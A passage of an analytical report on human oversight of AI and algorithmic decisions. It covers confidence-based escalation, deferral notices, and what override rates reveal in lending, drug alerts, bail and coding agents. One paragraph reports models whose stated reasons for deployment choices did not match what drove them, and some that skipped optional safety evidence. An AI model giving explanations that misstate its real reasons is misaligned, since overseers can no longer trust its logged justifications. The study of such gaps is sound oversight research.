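The eight models are weak by the standards of late 2026. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 newer systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, on 750 audits of patient records. In one audit, the system has to determine whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. For each audit, the system searches the record, gives a verdict and states its confidence as a percentage, without any hint about its accuracy. The researchers used half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system and the other half to test it.

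Stated confidence was only moderately useful for finding errors. Depending on the system, a randomly chosen correct verdict had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one between 56% and 71% of the time, counting ties as half. Chance would give 50%. More accurate systems were no better on this measure. Opus 5 was right on 75.7% of the cases used for choosing thresholds, and on 83.1% of the half it was most confident about. If a hospital had released only that half, about one in six of the released verdicts would still have been wrong.

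Modest differences in the quality of the confidence scores had a large effect on how many cases people had to review. Chatrath and colleagues set a target of 76% correct verdicts for the AI and reviewers together, and assumed that reviewers would get 90% of escalated cases right. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to meet the target GPT-5.4 had to escalate 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and the procedure found no workable threshold for it other than escalating every case. A system with few confidence values can operate at only a few escalation rates, so comparisons at a single target are rough.

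No clinician reviewed the escalated cases, so the 90% reviewer accuracy is an assumption. The paper also calculates the minimum accuracy reviewers would need on each system's escalated cases to meet the target, which is 68% for Sonnet 5, 81% for GPT-5.4 and 89% for GPT-5.6-Luna. At these settings, a hospital whose clinicians were right on 85% of escalated cases could use Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.4 but not GPT-5.6-Luna.

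A system may also need to recognise that information is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 programming and database tasks. In each task, the researchers removed or made unclear three to five pieces of information, such as how short a pit stop must be to count as "quick". Many of the gaps became apparent only after the AI had started work, and it could ask a simulated person for help.

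With full information, the four models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask for missing information, they solved 5% to 39%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, resolving 61% of the gaps, and 54% of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.4's questions were just as relevant, but it resolved only 23% of the gaps. On the programming tasks, no model resolved more than 36% of the gaps. The fall in solved tasks looks larger than these shares because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. In lending, an equivalent failure would be guessing an applicant's income instead of asking for a missing payslip.

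Models' explanations for such choices can also mislead. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested whether four models would look at optional safety evidence before a deployment decision. Claude Opus 4.8 nearly always looked, while o3 skipped the evidence most often. The models often cited the probability of a problem, but changing that probability had little effect on what they did. The way the evidence was presented could strongly affect close decisions, but the models rarely mentioned it. The reasons an organisation logs for an AI's escalations may therefore not be the ones that determined its choices.

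### Predicting errors in content moderation

An organisation can train a second model to predict when the first is wrong, rather than rely on the first model's stated confidence alone. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) did this for content moderation in *LLM Performance Predictors*. A language model labels each post as violating a policy, not violating it, or inconclusive because the evidence is insufficient or the policy is unclear. A simple statistical model then uses the language model's stated confidence, the probabilities it assigned to the possible labels and any "inconclusive" answer to estimate the chance that the label is right. Posts that score below a threshold go to a human moderator.

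In one test on English texts, GPT-4o-mini made 150 errors on about 900 labels. The best simple method escalated a label when its probability was close to that of the second most likely label, which sent 331 labels to moderators. The trained predictor sent 148. The paper reports a cost of $38 with the predictor, $132 with the simple method, and $127 when every label was trusted.

Those dollar figures exaggerate the saving. The cost formula adds a cost for each missed error and subtracts a credit for each caught one, so it counts every caught error twice. The paper's accuracy scores imply that the simple method caught 117 of the 150 errors and the predictor caught 105. The predictor therefore had slightly lower escalation recall (70% against 78%) but twice the precision (71% against 35%).

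The researchers set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error, so escalation saves money only if its precision is above 64%. If each error costs 1 unit and every cost is counted once, trusting every AI label without review costs 150 units. The predictor costs about 140 (45 missed errors plus 148 reviews at 0.64 each), only about 7% less. The simple method costs about 245, much more than either. This calculation assumes that moderators make no mistakes.

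The researchers ran the same comparison on short videos in 12 languages, where the predictor's results were more mixed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it lowered the escalation rate from 30% to 7%, and the reported cost fell from $51 to $40. But the accuracy scores imply that it caught only 8 of 45 errors, while the simple method caught about 30.

An escalation rule can also have high precision but miss most errors. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) describes an AI agent that judged 60 possible fraud cases and got 39 right. A rule for escalating its decisions selected two cases, and both were errors. The rule's precision was therefore 100%, but it found only 2 of the agent's 21 errors, a recall of about 10%. The researchers designed the rule after seeing where the agent failed, so it would probably do worse on new cases.

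Bachar and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), a later comparison on 56 comments, suggests that calibration still varies among newer models. It found an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 5 points for the largest GPT-5 models, but 17 points for Claude Sonnet and 19 for Claude Haiku. These figures are rough because the comparison used so few comments.

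### Answering, asking, abstaining or escalating

Many systems have more than two options. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, gave five small open models a choice of four actions: answer, ask for clarification, abstain or escalate. The researchers wrote 40 healthcare scenarios and made ten versions of each, for 400 cases.

In one scenario, a patient requests a refill of thyroid medicine. The AI should answer if the information is complete, ask for the dose if it is missing, and escalate if a later message mentions palpitations, tremor and weight loss. Other versions include an outdated summary or a contradiction between two sources. The researchers scored the models on 320 cases, of which 100 called for escalation, and weighted a missed escalation five times as heavily as an unnecessary one.

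The largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, chose an acceptable action in 97% of the cases with complete and consistent information, but it missed 32 of the 100 escalations. In 29 of those 32, it asked a question instead. Qwen3-1.7B chose acceptably in 91% of the complete and consistent cases but missed 97 escalations, mostly by answering instead. Good performance on such cases is therefore weak evidence that a model will escalate when it should.

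Llama-3.2-3B escalated only 10 of the 100 cases, asked for clarification in 70 and abstained in 12. A hospital dashboard that counted all three actions as "not handled by the AI alone" would show 92%, although only 10% of the cases had gone straight to a clinician. Gemma-3-4B made a similar mistake with the thyroid refill, naming the dangerous symptoms in its explanation but then asking for clarification instead of escalating.

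These results come from a prompt that told the models to check for missing or conflicting information and warned that missed escalations were more harmful than unnecessary ones. Compared with a neutral prompt, this prompt reduced Qwen3.5-9B's missed escalations from 48 to 32 but increased Gemma-3-4B's from 36 to 48, because Gemma asked more questions. The models' stated confidence averaged between 83% and 95% and hardly differed between right and wrong choices. Applying a confidence threshold did not improve any model's results.

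Zheng and colleagues then added rules that searched each case for signs of danger, contradiction or missing information. The rules reduced missed escalations to between 12 and 24, but caused unnecessary escalation in 7% to 17% of the other cases. They also depended on exact wording. In a separate check, they matched all 30 phrases they were written to catch, but none of 30 paraphrases, such as "dyspnea" for "shortness of breath". A rule meant to find numb arms also matched "pharmacy, lot number", which contains the letters "arm" and "numb".

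One researcher wrote the answer key and no clinician checked it, so the scores measure agreement with a policy written for the study. The models tested are also far smaller than the leading models, which may well miss fewer escalations. The benchmark is more useful for its method than for its scores. It changes one fact in a case and checks whether the AI's action changes too.

### How a deferral notice affects the reviewer

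When an AI escalates a case, the reviewer often knows that it has declined to decide, and this may affect the reviewer's decision. Calculations of the value of escalation usually assume instead that people decide escalated cases as they would without any AI.

In an early test, described in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022), Bondi, Koster and colleagues asked 198 online participants to look for animals in photographs from the Serengeti. The AI had deferred on every photograph but had still made a prediction for each, and the researchers chose a set on which those predictions were right half the time. Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a notice that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction and 20 with both.

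Participants were right on 58.4% of photographs with no message and on 61.9% with the notice alone. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy, so the notice alone was the best message. The researchers suggest that the notice made people concentrate harder, though they did not test this. They warn that the result may not carry over to other tasks.

As in the ultrasound study, average human accuracy was a poor guide to human accuracy on cases that were hard for the AI. In the project's historical data, individual volunteers labelled 96.1% of photographs correctly, but the participants were wrong on around 40% of the deferred photographs. Part of the difference arose because the study used different people and deliberately included many photographs the AI got wrong.

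Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested the effect on 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician assessed nine real patients with acute respiratory failure, deciding separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were contributing to it, and which treatments to give. They assessed the first three patients without AI predictions. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all the AI's predictions, while 134 saw "the model defers to you" in place of those the researchers had marked as unreliable.

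The researchers selected these unreliable predictions by hand, and the AI's average accuracy on them was only 10%. The table shows how clinicians performed on the relevant conditions. It gives false diagnoses as a share of cases without the condition, and missed diagnoses as a share of cases with it.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld, with notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
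| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| False diagnoses | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Withholding bad predictions prevented most of the harm to diagnostic accuracy, but the clinicians made fewer false diagnoses and missed more real ones than they had without AI. The increase in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, could be due to chance. Missed treatments also rose, by 35% in relative terms, and that increase was statistically significant.

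Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent. They had all passed a question checking that they knew it was not, but may not have kept this in mind. Or the predictions still on display may have drawn their attention to the other conditions. If a clinician sees a high score for pneumonia and a blank for heart failure, pneumonia is the easier diagnosis to think of. This could not happen in the wildlife experiment, where participants had only one question to answer about each photograph. Jabbour and colleagues did not test these explanations, so it is unclear whether a differently worded notice would help.

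The study has other limits. It was an online survey in which mistakes did not harm any patients. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain some of the differences. A real system would be worse than the researchers at identifying which predictions to withhold.

Even so, an organisation should measure its reviewers' error rate on escalated cases, using the same notice that reviewers see in daily work. The lender should count wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately. If a deferral notice made staff more cautious, they might approve fewer bad loans and refuse more good applicants, while their overall error rate stayed at 15%.

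## What an override rate measures

The lender can calculate its override rate from its log, but the rate counts both corrections of wrong recommendations and rejections of correct ones.

### One number, three unknowns

Let e be the share of reviewed recommendations that are wrong. The detection rate, d, is the share of those wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides. The false-override rate, f, is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer overrides. Overrides of wrong recommendations then make up e × d of all reviewed cases, and overrides of correct ones make up (1 − e) × f, so

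override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f.

The log gives only the left-hand side, and one equation cannot fix the three unknowns on the right.

Suppose two reviewers each decide the same 1,500 escalated applications, 360 of which the AI got wrong (e = 24%). Reviewer A has a detection rate (d) of 75% and a false-override rate (f) of 5%. Reviewer B does not read the files and overrides 21.8% of the AI's decisions at random, so d and f are both 21.8%.

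| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 270 | 78 | 0 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 57 | 249 | 0 |
| Override rate | 21.8% | 21.8% | 0% |
| Errors left | 147 | about 530 | 360 |

On a yes-or-no decision, an override either corrects a wrong recommendation or turns a correct one into an error. Reviewer B has the same override rate as Reviewer A but leaves the lender with about 170 more errors than if staff had accepted every recommendation. The same 327 overrides could leave anywhere from 33 errors, if every one corrected a wrong recommendation, to 687, if none did.

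Reviewers' error rate doesn't determine their override rate either. The lender's staff err on 225 (15%) of the escalated applications. They could make that many errors with an override rate of 9%, by overriding 135 of the 360 wrong recommendations and no correct ones, or with a rate of 39%, by overriding all 360 wrong recommendations and 225 correct ones.

If the lender knows e from an audit, the override rate sets an upper limit on d. Staff can't override more wrong recommendations than they override in total, so d is at most the override rate divided by e. If they overrode only 3% of the escalated applications, or 45, they caught at most 45 of the 360 errors, and d is at most 12.5%. A very low override rate can therefore prove that reviewers miss most errors, provided the AI makes many, but a higher rate can't prove that they catch most of them.

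### Why no fixed range is healthy

A perfect reviewer, who overrides every wrong recommendation and no correct ones, has an override rate equal to e, the AI's error rate among the reviewed cases. The ideal override rate therefore changes whenever e does. A fixed target range doesn't account for this. For example, an organisation might set a rule that reviewers should override between 10% and 25% of recommendations, on the theory that a lower rate suggests rubber-stamping and a higher one suggests a bad AI or stubborn staff.

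The table shows what would happen if Reviewer A kept the same d and f but received different cases from the lender.

| Cases reviewed | Perfect reviewer's override rate | Reviewer A's override rate | Errors if nobody reviews | Errors after A's review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 escalated | 24% | 21.8% | 360 | 147 |
| All 10,000 | 6% | 9.2% | 600 | 620 |
| 8,500 released | 2.8% | 7.0% | 240 | 473 |

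Reviewer A would satisfy the rule on escalated applications and break it on the others, despite working the same way on both. The perfect reviewer would break it too. The last two columns show that a reviewer who is useful on escalated cases can do harm on easier ones. On the released applications, A would correct 180 errors and create 413. A real reviewer would probably make fewer false overrides on easy cases, so the harm might be smaller.

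Staff could also easily meet a target override rate without reading the cases. If they have overridden 6% of their cases by the last week of the month, they can reach a 10% target by picking more to override.

### What studies of drug-safety alerts found

Hospitals have measured override rates for longer than most organisations because prescribing software has long warned doctors about allergies, drug interactions and doses. Most of this software applies fixed rules, but doctors face the same choice as people who review AI decisions, which is whether to follow the recommendation or override it.

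*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured every term in the equation. Two junior pharmacists in Shanghai reviewed 213 past prescriptions with warnings from a language model. Senior pharmacists who had not seen the warnings decided separately which prescriptions were faulty. The model warned about 77 prescriptions and was wrong about 15 of them (e = 19.5%). The junior pharmacists overrode 10 of the 15 wrong warnings (d = 66.7%) and 1 of the 62 correct ones (f = 1.6%). The override rate was therefore 11 in 77, or 14.3%.

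The senior pharmacists later re-examined disputed cases and decided that three of the 15 warnings marked wrong had been right. The junior pharmacists had accepted all three, so they had caught 10 of 12 wrong warnings. Correcting the answer key raises the estimate of d from 67% to 83%, while the override rate stays at 14.3%.

The study also gives a real example of why a fixed range fails. In this sample, 29% of prescriptions were faulty. Liu and colleagues calculate that about 47% of the model's warnings would have been wrong if 10% of prescriptions had been faulty, and about 65% if 5% had been. With the same d and f, the same pharmacists would have overridden about 32% of warnings in the first case and 44% in the second, instead of 14%.

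Override rates for older alert systems were much higher. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Depending on the study, researchers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

To make that judgement, researchers usually write criteria for each type of alert, and pharmacists or doctors then apply them to the patient's record. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, did this for warnings about drugs that can be dangerous for patients with weak kidneys. They checked how the patient's kidney function had changed over six months, whether the record supported the doctor's stated reason (for example, that the patient had tolerated the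 drug before), and whether the doctor had already tried a substitute. Only 29% of 289 overrides met the criteria. The judges' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.93, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This means the criteria were clear, but not necessarily right. In one intensive-care study that Poly and colleagues describe, harm was six times as common after overrides judged inappropriate, which is some evidence that such judgements matter for patients.

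These studies usually check only the overridden alerts, so they measure the share of overrides that were correct. That share is 83% for Reviewer A and 24% for Reviewer B. It distinguishes the two reviewers very well, but it can't be used to calculate d because nobody has checked the alerts that doctors accepted.

Staff who override a larger share of alerts can still make fewer inappropriate overrides. Poly and colleagues list a study by Wong and colleagues in which intensive-care staff overrode 92% of drug-interaction alerts, and one by Nanji and colleagues in which doctors treating outpatients overrode 60%. Evaluators considered 82% of the intensive-care overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the outpatient ones. Out of every 100 alerts, the intensive-care staff therefore made about 17 inappropriate overrides and the outpatient doctors about 53. The patients and alerts differed, so this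 is not a fair comparison of the two groups.

A very high override rate can put a lower bound on f even if nobody checks the accepted alerts. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, found that doctors at two hospitals in Riyadh had overridden 95.2% of 4.4 million alerts. Two pharmacists judged 79.5% of a sample of 307 overrides appropriate. The sample included similar numbers of most alert types, and weighting the types by how common they were raises the figure to about 87%. So out of every 100 alerts, doctors rightly overrode about 82, wrongly overrode about 13 and accepted about 5. Even if all 5 accepted alerts deserved to be followed, doctors overrode 13 of the 18 that did, so f is at least 70%. They also overrode nearly all of the useless alerts, because they overrode nearly all alerts.

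The Riyadh pharmacists also found that 246 of the 307 alerts had followed the software's own rules. Since they judged only 63 overrides inappropriate, doctors were right to override at least 183 of those 246 alerts. An alert can follow the rules and still be wrong for the patient, for example when it warns about a duplicate drug that a doctor prescribed on purpose. Anyone who reports e should therefore say whether they judged alerts by the software's rules or by what was right for the patient.

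Recent override rates are no lower. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) found that staff at an Alabama hospital overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in 2023. In 70% of cases the patient had received the same drug before, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded, so many of the alerts were probably unnecessary. Masud and colleagues also consider that staff may override most alerts out of habit. Both explanations could be true, since if 30% of the alerts deserved attention, staff overrode at least 96% of those.

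An override may not mean that the doctor disagrees with the alert. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), doctors overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 88% of those overrides, the reason they chose was that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. A log would record these as rejections, although a careful reviewer might do the same. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) advises managers to look at response times, stated reasons and later safety as well, rather than rely on a single override rate.

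### Changes over time and gaps between reviewers

A change in the override rate doesn't identify its cause. Suppose Reviewer A's rate on escalated applications falls from 21.8% to 15.8%. A may have become tired or complacent, so that d fell from 75% to 50%. Or a software update may have cut the AI's error rate on these cases from 24% to about 15%, while A worked as well as before. The lender can start by checking whether the software, the escalation threshold or the mix of applicants changed at the same time. The override rate can also stay steady while a reviewer's work changes, because a fall in d and a rise in f can cancel out.

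*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai where software checks each prescription before the doctor can issue it. In March 2024, 22% of flagged prescriptions were not issued, and in May, 40% were not. In April, the hospital's pharmacists had changed a dosage rule for a nasal spray given to children. Flags for that spray rose from a handful a month to 3,022 in May, and over the year, 85% of the prescriptions with such flags were not issued. If that percentage also held in May, the figure for all other flags was about 24%, close to March's 22%. The new rule therefore explains nearly all of the increase, which could be mistaken for doctors becoming much more willing to heed the software.

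A gap between two reviewers' override rates is easier to interpret if the organisation assigns cases at random. Both reviewers then face about the same e, so a lasting gap means that they differ in d, f or both, though either could be the better reviewer. Gaps can also arise by chance when reviewers see few cases. A reviewer who sees 50 cases a month and has a long-run rate of 21.8% could easily have a monthly rate anywhere from 10% to 33%.

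When cases are not randomly assigned, differences in the cases may explain why some reviewers override more often than others. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers a single alert, about painkillers that some patients break down slowly for genetic reasons. The overall override rate stayed between 34% and 40% every year from 2020 to 2024, but the rate was 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology. Doctors overrode 60% of the alerts for patients with an earlier prescription for such a painkiller, and the paper's counts imply that they overrode only about 4% of the rest. Rheumatologists may override more often because they see more patients who already take these drugs.

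Cho and colleagues read the records to compare prescribers with different override rates. Among the prescribers who received the most kidney warnings, the 25 who overrode most often overrode 95.0% of them, and the others overrode 78.9%. Cho and colleagues judged nearly equal shares of these overrides appropriate, 28.4% for the frequent overriders and 31.6% for the others. Out of every 100 warnings, the frequent overriders therefore made about 27 appropriate overrides and 68 inappropriate ones, compared with 25 and 54 for the others. Most of the gap consisted of inappropriate overrides, so it was a good reason to review the frequent overriders first. But a hospital that reviewed only them would have missed that the others also overrode most of the warnings they should have followed. Cho and colleagues say the optimal override rate is uncertain.

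### Police risk scores and coding agents

Spanish police officers kept VioGén's risk score about 95% of the time, so they changed about 5% of scores. If 10% of the scores were too low, officers corrected at most half of them, but if only 2% were too low, they may have corrected them all. The share of scores that were too low is hard to measure. According to Interior Ministry figures in the New York Times report on VioGén, about 14% of women whom the tool rated as low risk later reported further harm, but this doesn't mean that 14% of the low scores were wrong, because "low" describes a probability and some women at low risk will still be attacked.

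The 5% also covers only cases where officers thought the score was too low. In January 2025 the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad (2025), the part of Spain's Interior Ministry responsible for the police, issued the protocol for the current version, VioGén-2. It allows officers to raise a score if they see signs of danger that the questionnaire does not cover, but not to lower one. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) likewise describes officers increasing the score by hand. An officer who thinks a score is too high has to keep it, and the case is logged as acceptance.

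Officers can also change the result without overriding it. The 2025 protocol lets them redo the initial questionnaire as often as necessary until the file goes to the court, and only the final version counts. If an officer reconsiders an answer and the score rises from low to medium, the tool has produced the new score, so no override has taken place. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit, concludes from the 95% figure that the system decides which protection women get. That reasonably describes where most scores come from, but the figure doesn't measure how carefully officers answered the questions or considered the result.

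The same people can have very different override rates for different kinds of recommendation. Claude Code, a programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command and can present a plan for approval before it starts work. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans.

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. That may be right, but a careful user would also approve 97% of prompts if only 3% of the commands were objectionable, and Anthropic acknowledges that most are probably routine. The 39% shows that users are willing to refuse the agent, but not that they check commands badly, because a plan contains many choices and a user may reject it just to change one. Anthropic had to run a separate experiment with planted dangerous commands to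 measure detection directly.

The 97% approval rate also leaves out every command that no longer triggers a prompt. About half of active users of the command-line version have written rules that let certain commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts turned off. If users mostly switch off prompts they find pointless, a higher share of the remaining prompts should be for commands worth refusing, and the approval rate could fall even if no one becomes more careful.

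### Direction, severity and effort

Credit scoring has separate names for overrides in each direction. In a high-side override, a lender refuses an applicant who scored above the approval cut-off. In a low-side override, the lender approves an applicant who scored below the cut-off.

The difference matters if, as before, a wrong approval costs the lender $2,000 and a wrong refusal only $200. Suppose that two reviewers each make 100 overrides and are right about 80. The first makes only high-side overrides, preventing 80 bad loans and turning away 20 good applicants, which saves the lender $156,000. The second makes only low-side overrides, approving 80 good applicants and 20 who default, which costs the lender $24,000. But the second reviewer gives 80 people loans that the AI would have wrongly denied them. A lender should also compare low-side overrides across groups of applicants, because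 staff who make exceptions mainly for one group can discriminate even when the scores are fair.

Drug alerts usually only warn against something the doctor has ordered. If a dangerous prescription triggers no alert, the doctor has nothing to override, so the override rate doesn't count the case.

Splitting the rate by severity can show whether reviewers respond to the content of a recommendation. At the Alabama hospital, staff overrode alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions almost as often as other alerts (98.5% versus 98.9%). Doctors overrode 30% of the painkiller alerts for patients who break the drug down most slowly and 39% for those with a milder form of the problem. This is some evidence that they took the risk into account, though it would be stronger if someone had checked that the alerts were equally reliable for both groups.

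An override rate also depends on how much work an override takes. The Shanghai hospital that Tang and colleagues studied had three levels of alert.

| Alert level | What the doctor had to do to keep the prescription unchanged | Flagged prescriptions not issued |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 1.0% |
| Warning | Write a reason | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Not possible | 96.9% |

At the warning level, doctors had to give a reason only if they disagreed. The hospital probably used the stricter levels for more serious problems, so the table does not isolate the effect of effort. But the differences are large enough that effort probably explains some of them.

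Whether requiring reviewers to give a reason for an override improves decisions depends on which overrides it discourages. If the requirement made Reviewer A drop a third of both the correct and the mistaken overrides, A's override rate would fall from 21.8% to 14.5% and the errors left would rise from 147 to 218. If it made A drop only the 57 mistaken overrides, the rate would fall to 18% and only 90 errors would be left. A manager who sees the rate fall after introducing the requirement can't tell which happened.

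Requiring a reason also does not guarantee that anyone has thought about the case. In Riyadh, the software asked doctors to choose a reason from a menu, and for 37.7% of overrides they chose "no overridden reason selected". When they typed a reason, 68% of the entries were meaningless strings such as "CCCC". Doctors in Alabama told Masud and colleagues that they often expect a false alert and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option.

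Overriding a drug alert is usually quicker than following it, because following it means changing the prescription. For the lender's staff, or a Spanish police officer using VioGén, accepting is quicker. Override rates above 95% for drug alerts and around 5% for VioGén could therefore both result from busy people doing whatever takes less time. A lender that asks staff for a written reason when they override could also ask for one on a random sample of acceptances, so that agreeing is not always less work.

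## Whether overrides make decisions better

A pharmacist can often tell from a patient's record whether a doctor was right to override a drug alert. Bail, lending and hiring decisions are harder to check because they depend on predictions, and the decision itself can prevent anyone from finding out whether the prediction was right.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Researchers can check the outcomes of a judge's overrides towards release but not of overrides towards detention, because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. This is called the selective labels problem.

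Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 bail cases from 2016 to 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, and recommended release in about 84% of cases. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. More than half of all overrides were still towards detention, because the algorithm recommended release much more often.

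Observed outcomes can also mislead. High-risk defendants whom judges released against the algorithm's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to commit misconduct than low-risk defendants whom judges released in line with it. This confirms that the high-risk group was riskier, but the judges may still have released the safest people in it.

Guessing at the missing outcomes doesn't help much. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that every detained defendant would have committed misconduct if released or that none would.

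Researchers have better ways to fill the gap. If a court assigns cases to judges roughly at random, all the judges receive similar defendants. The outcomes of people released by lenient judges then indicate what would have happened if strict judges had released the similar people they detained. A lender could also assign applications to its staff at random. The outcomes of applicants approved by the most lenient staff member would then provide evidence about people whom colleagues would have refused.

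A court can also choose at random which cases come with a recommendation. Any lasting difference between decisions made with and without one must then be due to the recommendation. This measures the effect of showing the recommendation, not the quality of each override.

Independent experts can also decide the cases again, as they did with drug alerts. But in a bail case, an expert can only make another prediction, and may make the same mistakes as the judge.

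### Comparing judges with an algorithm at the same release rate

A judge might override an algorithm because she disagrees about which defendants are risky, or because she wants to detain more people than it recommends. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm set to release the same share of defendants as that judge, in order to measure only the first kind of disagreement.

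Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 800 defendants, of whom 136 (17%) commit misconduct. To match her release rate, the algorithm would release the 800 defendants with the lowest risk scores. Outcomes are known for the 700 of those defendants whom she also released, but not for the 100 she detained.

Other judges on comparable shifts received similar defendants and released different shares of those with low scores. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate for these defendants against the misconduct rate among those released. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if judges released everyone with a low score. If that rate is 14%, the algorithm's 800 releases would lead to 112 cases of misconduct, 24 fewer than the judge's. The comparison would show no difference for a judge who agreed with the algorithm's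 ranking but preferred a different release rate.

Angelova and colleagues repeated this for a range of score cut-offs and compared all 62 judges with the algorithm. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it and 10% did better. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of judges (standard error 14 points) did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people.

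The misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9%, and the researchers estimate that it would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone. The judges therefore detained people who were, on average, safer than those they released. Releasing everyone would still have increased incidents from about 13 to about 15 per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free to commit them.

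The method depends on extending the line correctly. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the judges beyond that point, at least 87% still did worse than the algorithm. The estimate that 10% of judges did better is less certain. Its standard error is 6 points, so the true share could be close to zero or above 20%. Still, the differences between judges seem to last. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after an adjustment for chance.

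The judges saw the algorithm's recommendation in every case. The study therefore compares the algorithm alone with judges who had its help, and doesn't show how well the same judges would have done without it.

### What the better judges did differently

To look for explanations, Angelova and colleagues separated the judges who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm from the rest. The first group's misconduct rate was 3.5 points higher than the algorithm's. The second group's overall rate was 1.5 points lower, although this group is larger than the 10% of judges who outperformed the algorithm.

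The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar criminal records. A court therefore could not have used override rates to tell which judges to trust. Experience, gender, political affiliation and a law degree didn't predict performance either. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but the researchers could not say why.

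The two groups of judges seem to differ mainly in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs, and the predicted decisions of the two groups led to almost the same misconduct rates. The better judges' real decisions were better than their predicted ones and the other judges' were worse, so something outside the algorithm's inputs was helping the first group and misleading the second.

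The pretrial reports that judges read give some idea of where the weaker judges went wrong. These judges were much less likely to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact was a strong predictor of risk. They gave too little weight to warnings that did predict misconduct, such as a pretrial officer's note that the defendant posed a threat to others. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the weaker ones put more weight on race, and the better ones put more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

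The weaker judges also reacted more strongly to unrelated events. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed after such cases.

Release conditions, as well as better prediction, may explain the better judges' results. The weaker judges set money bail more often, while the better judges were 9 percentage points more likely to order drug or alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision. If those conditions prevented some misconduct, the better judges' results would look good even if these judges were no better at choosing whom to release.

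### A trial that randomised the recommendation

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) compares a judge alone, a judge with an algorithm's recommendation, and the algorithm alone. The data come from Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges choose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. The judge received the Public Safety Assessment's risk scores and a recommendation in a random half of cases, and neither in the rest.

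A judge can err by granting a signature bond to someone who then commits a new crime, or by demanding cash bail from someone who would not have committed one. The second error cannot be observed directly, but random assignment lets researchers measure whether it became more or less common. The table gives invented numbers for 1,000 cases of each type.

| | Without recommendation | With recommendation |
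|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 560 | 570 |
| Signature bond, new crime | 190 | 170 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 260 |

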